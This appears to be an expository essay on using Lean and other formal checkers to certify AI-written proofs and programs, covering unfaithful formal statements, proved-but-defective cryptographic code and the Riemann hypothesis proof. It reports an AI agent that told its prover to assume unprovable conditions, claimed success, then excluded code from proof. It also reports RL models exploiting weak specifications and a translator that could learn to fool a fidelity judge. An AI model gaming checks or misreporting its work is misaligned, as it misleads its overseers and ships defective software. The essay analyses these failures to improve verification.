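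The estimate is rough because similarity scores can be wrong in both directions. Goldbach's conjecture and its altered version look almost identical, so a score could easily miss the difference, while a faithful statement in unusual notation could score badly. Two methods can also each flag about 15% of statements without flagging the same ones. Still, the result shows that even a perfect kernel record is little evidence that the statements are faithful. These mismatches came from the benchmark, which supplied the statements, and not from the provers.

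Sometimes the mismatch is much easier to see. OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers included Lean code for 290 theorems. According to Xena, about 38 of these files don't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed they did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4.

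### Proved programs with serious defects

The same problem arises in software, where a specification takes the place of the theorem's statement. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified with GNATprove, a tool that turns a program's required properties into logical conditions and tries to prove them. GNATprove proved all 49,280 conditions, but the software still had serious defects.

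In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two inputs when deriving the encryption keys. When the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the handshake worked but the first encrypted packet failed. In FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, a routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version. Official test data for the larger versions exposed the error.

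For both programs, GNATprove had proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside the allowed memory. A full specification could have caught the defects, unless its writer had misread the standard in the same way as the programmer. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. OpenSSH was a better check because other people had written it.

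The agent also cheated by telling GNATprove to assume conditions it couldn't prove, then reporting success. After Philipp prohibited this, it excluded parts of the code from proof. Lean has a good defense against the first trick, because it can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that `sorry` introduces.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used a formal checker to supply the reward for training models to write programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. The reward from verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the rise came from exploiting weak specifications. A hypothetical specification for a sorting program, for example, might require only that the output be in order, which a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy.

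The reward measured how often the model satisfied the specifications it was given, not how often it solved the intended tasks. In the rubric section's terms, the checker removed the verifier error, V − S, but left the rubric error, S − C.

After Tan removed underspecified and vulnerable tasks, a new run raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The new run also let the model revise its work over several turns, so the difference between 31.1% and the first result of 58.1% doesn't measure how much of that first result came from cheating.

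### Does a formal proof certify the written one?

Suppose the statement is right and the kernel accepts a Lean translation of a written proof. It is tempting to label the written proof correct, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why this can fail. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) = 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorization and produced a valid proof. A developer who used Lean's verdict to label the written proof would have recorded a false accept.

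A similar difference exists in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, because its proof uses a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a substantially different argument. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem, but it doesn't certify those steps of the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

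They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguity is in general harder than any computable problem. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary proofs go wrong.

Lean can still provide very reliable labels for some written proofs. If it proves that the answer to a problem is 2112, then any proof that the answer is 4048 must be wrong, and a verifier that accepts one has made a false accept. But the result doesn't show that a given written proof of 2112 is valid. To certify that proof, someone has to check that each Lean step matches the original. The block format from the previous section makes this comparison easier, but no kernel checks the blocks.

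### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These difficulties nearly disappear when people write the formal statement in advance and nobody needs the written argument. The best example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on November 20, 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read.

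The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Loeffler and Stoll described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before the proof existed, so the prover could not have made it easier to prove.

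Even this line needed correction, because Loeffler's first version lacked the condition s ≠ 1, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns one, about −0.977. If that arbitrary value had been 0, the hypothesis as stated would have been false. Two mathematicians pointed out the problem, and Lean can now prove that the versions with and without the condition are equivalent.

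The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already examined the statement.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted the proof. They read an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

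Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also records that an older release of the proof checker con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer release supported that kind of definition and accepted the proof. A learned verifier would probably have given a score in either case.

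An explanation that people can follow is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms and proves none of them outright. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman argues that a Lean certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for human scrutiny, because believing it amounts to an appeal to authority. His objection is a good reason to keep working on the explanation, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain.

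### Cost and coverage

Formal proofs now take much less human effort to write. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. In Philipp's project, FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, while a similar implementation took a junior developer about six weeks. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but calls this single comparison illustrative.

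Checking is fast by comparison, at least with suitable hardware. The full Riemann proof took nanoda 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche just over three minutes on 64. Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The statement can be harder to get right than the proof. Mathlib lacks some of the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, so one formal version relies on more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library determine what its statement means. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and calls Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that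 the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against a mistake that makes the statement false, but much weaker evidence against one that makes it easier to prove.

Tan notes that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier effort to formalize a research result, expert mathematicians took a month just to translate the key theorem's statement. A developer who wants formal rewards for thousands of problems can't spend a month on each, so a model will usually translate them.

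### How a learned judge can bring the shared error back

A developer might train a translator to write the formal statements and a second model to judge whether they match the originals. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe one such judge, FormalAlign, as a way to reduce the work of review, but they caution that its score doesn't establish that two statements are equivalent.

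Suppose a translator turns 100 problems into formal statements, of which 85 are faithful and 15 are too easy. The generator proves 17 of the faithful statements and 12 of the easy ones. The kernel accepts all 29 proofs, but 12 of them, or 41%, prove the wrong statement. This share is higher than 15% because the generator proves easier statements more often.

Adding a fidelity judge that passes 95% of the faithful statements and 20% of the unfaithful ones lowers the share of accepted proofs with the wrong statement to about 13%. But if the translator then trains on the combined reward, it can learn to write easily proved, unfaithful statements that the judge accepts. If the judge ends up passing 80% of the unfaithful statements, the share rises to 37%, even if the translator writes them no more often than before. Evaluating the system with the same judge, or a distilled copy, would miss the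 whole increase. The kernel can't detect it either, since all the proofs are valid.

Lean can sometimes check whether two formal statements are equivalent. The Riemann release includes its own wording of the hypothesis, and Lean accepts a one-step proof that this wording is equivalent to Mathlib's. But any two true theorems are logically equivalent, so a long proof of equivalence may just prove both statements separately. If a person has already written a trustworthy statement, having the generator prove that one is safer.

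When models must write the formal statements, experts can audit a random sample of those with accepted proofs. They only need to check that each formal statement and its definitions match the original problem, not read the proof. If all 59 statements in a sample were faithful, the mismatch rate among accepted proofs would be below 5% with 95% confidence, by the calculation in the previous section. As with audits of proofs, the sample has to come from the current translator and generator.
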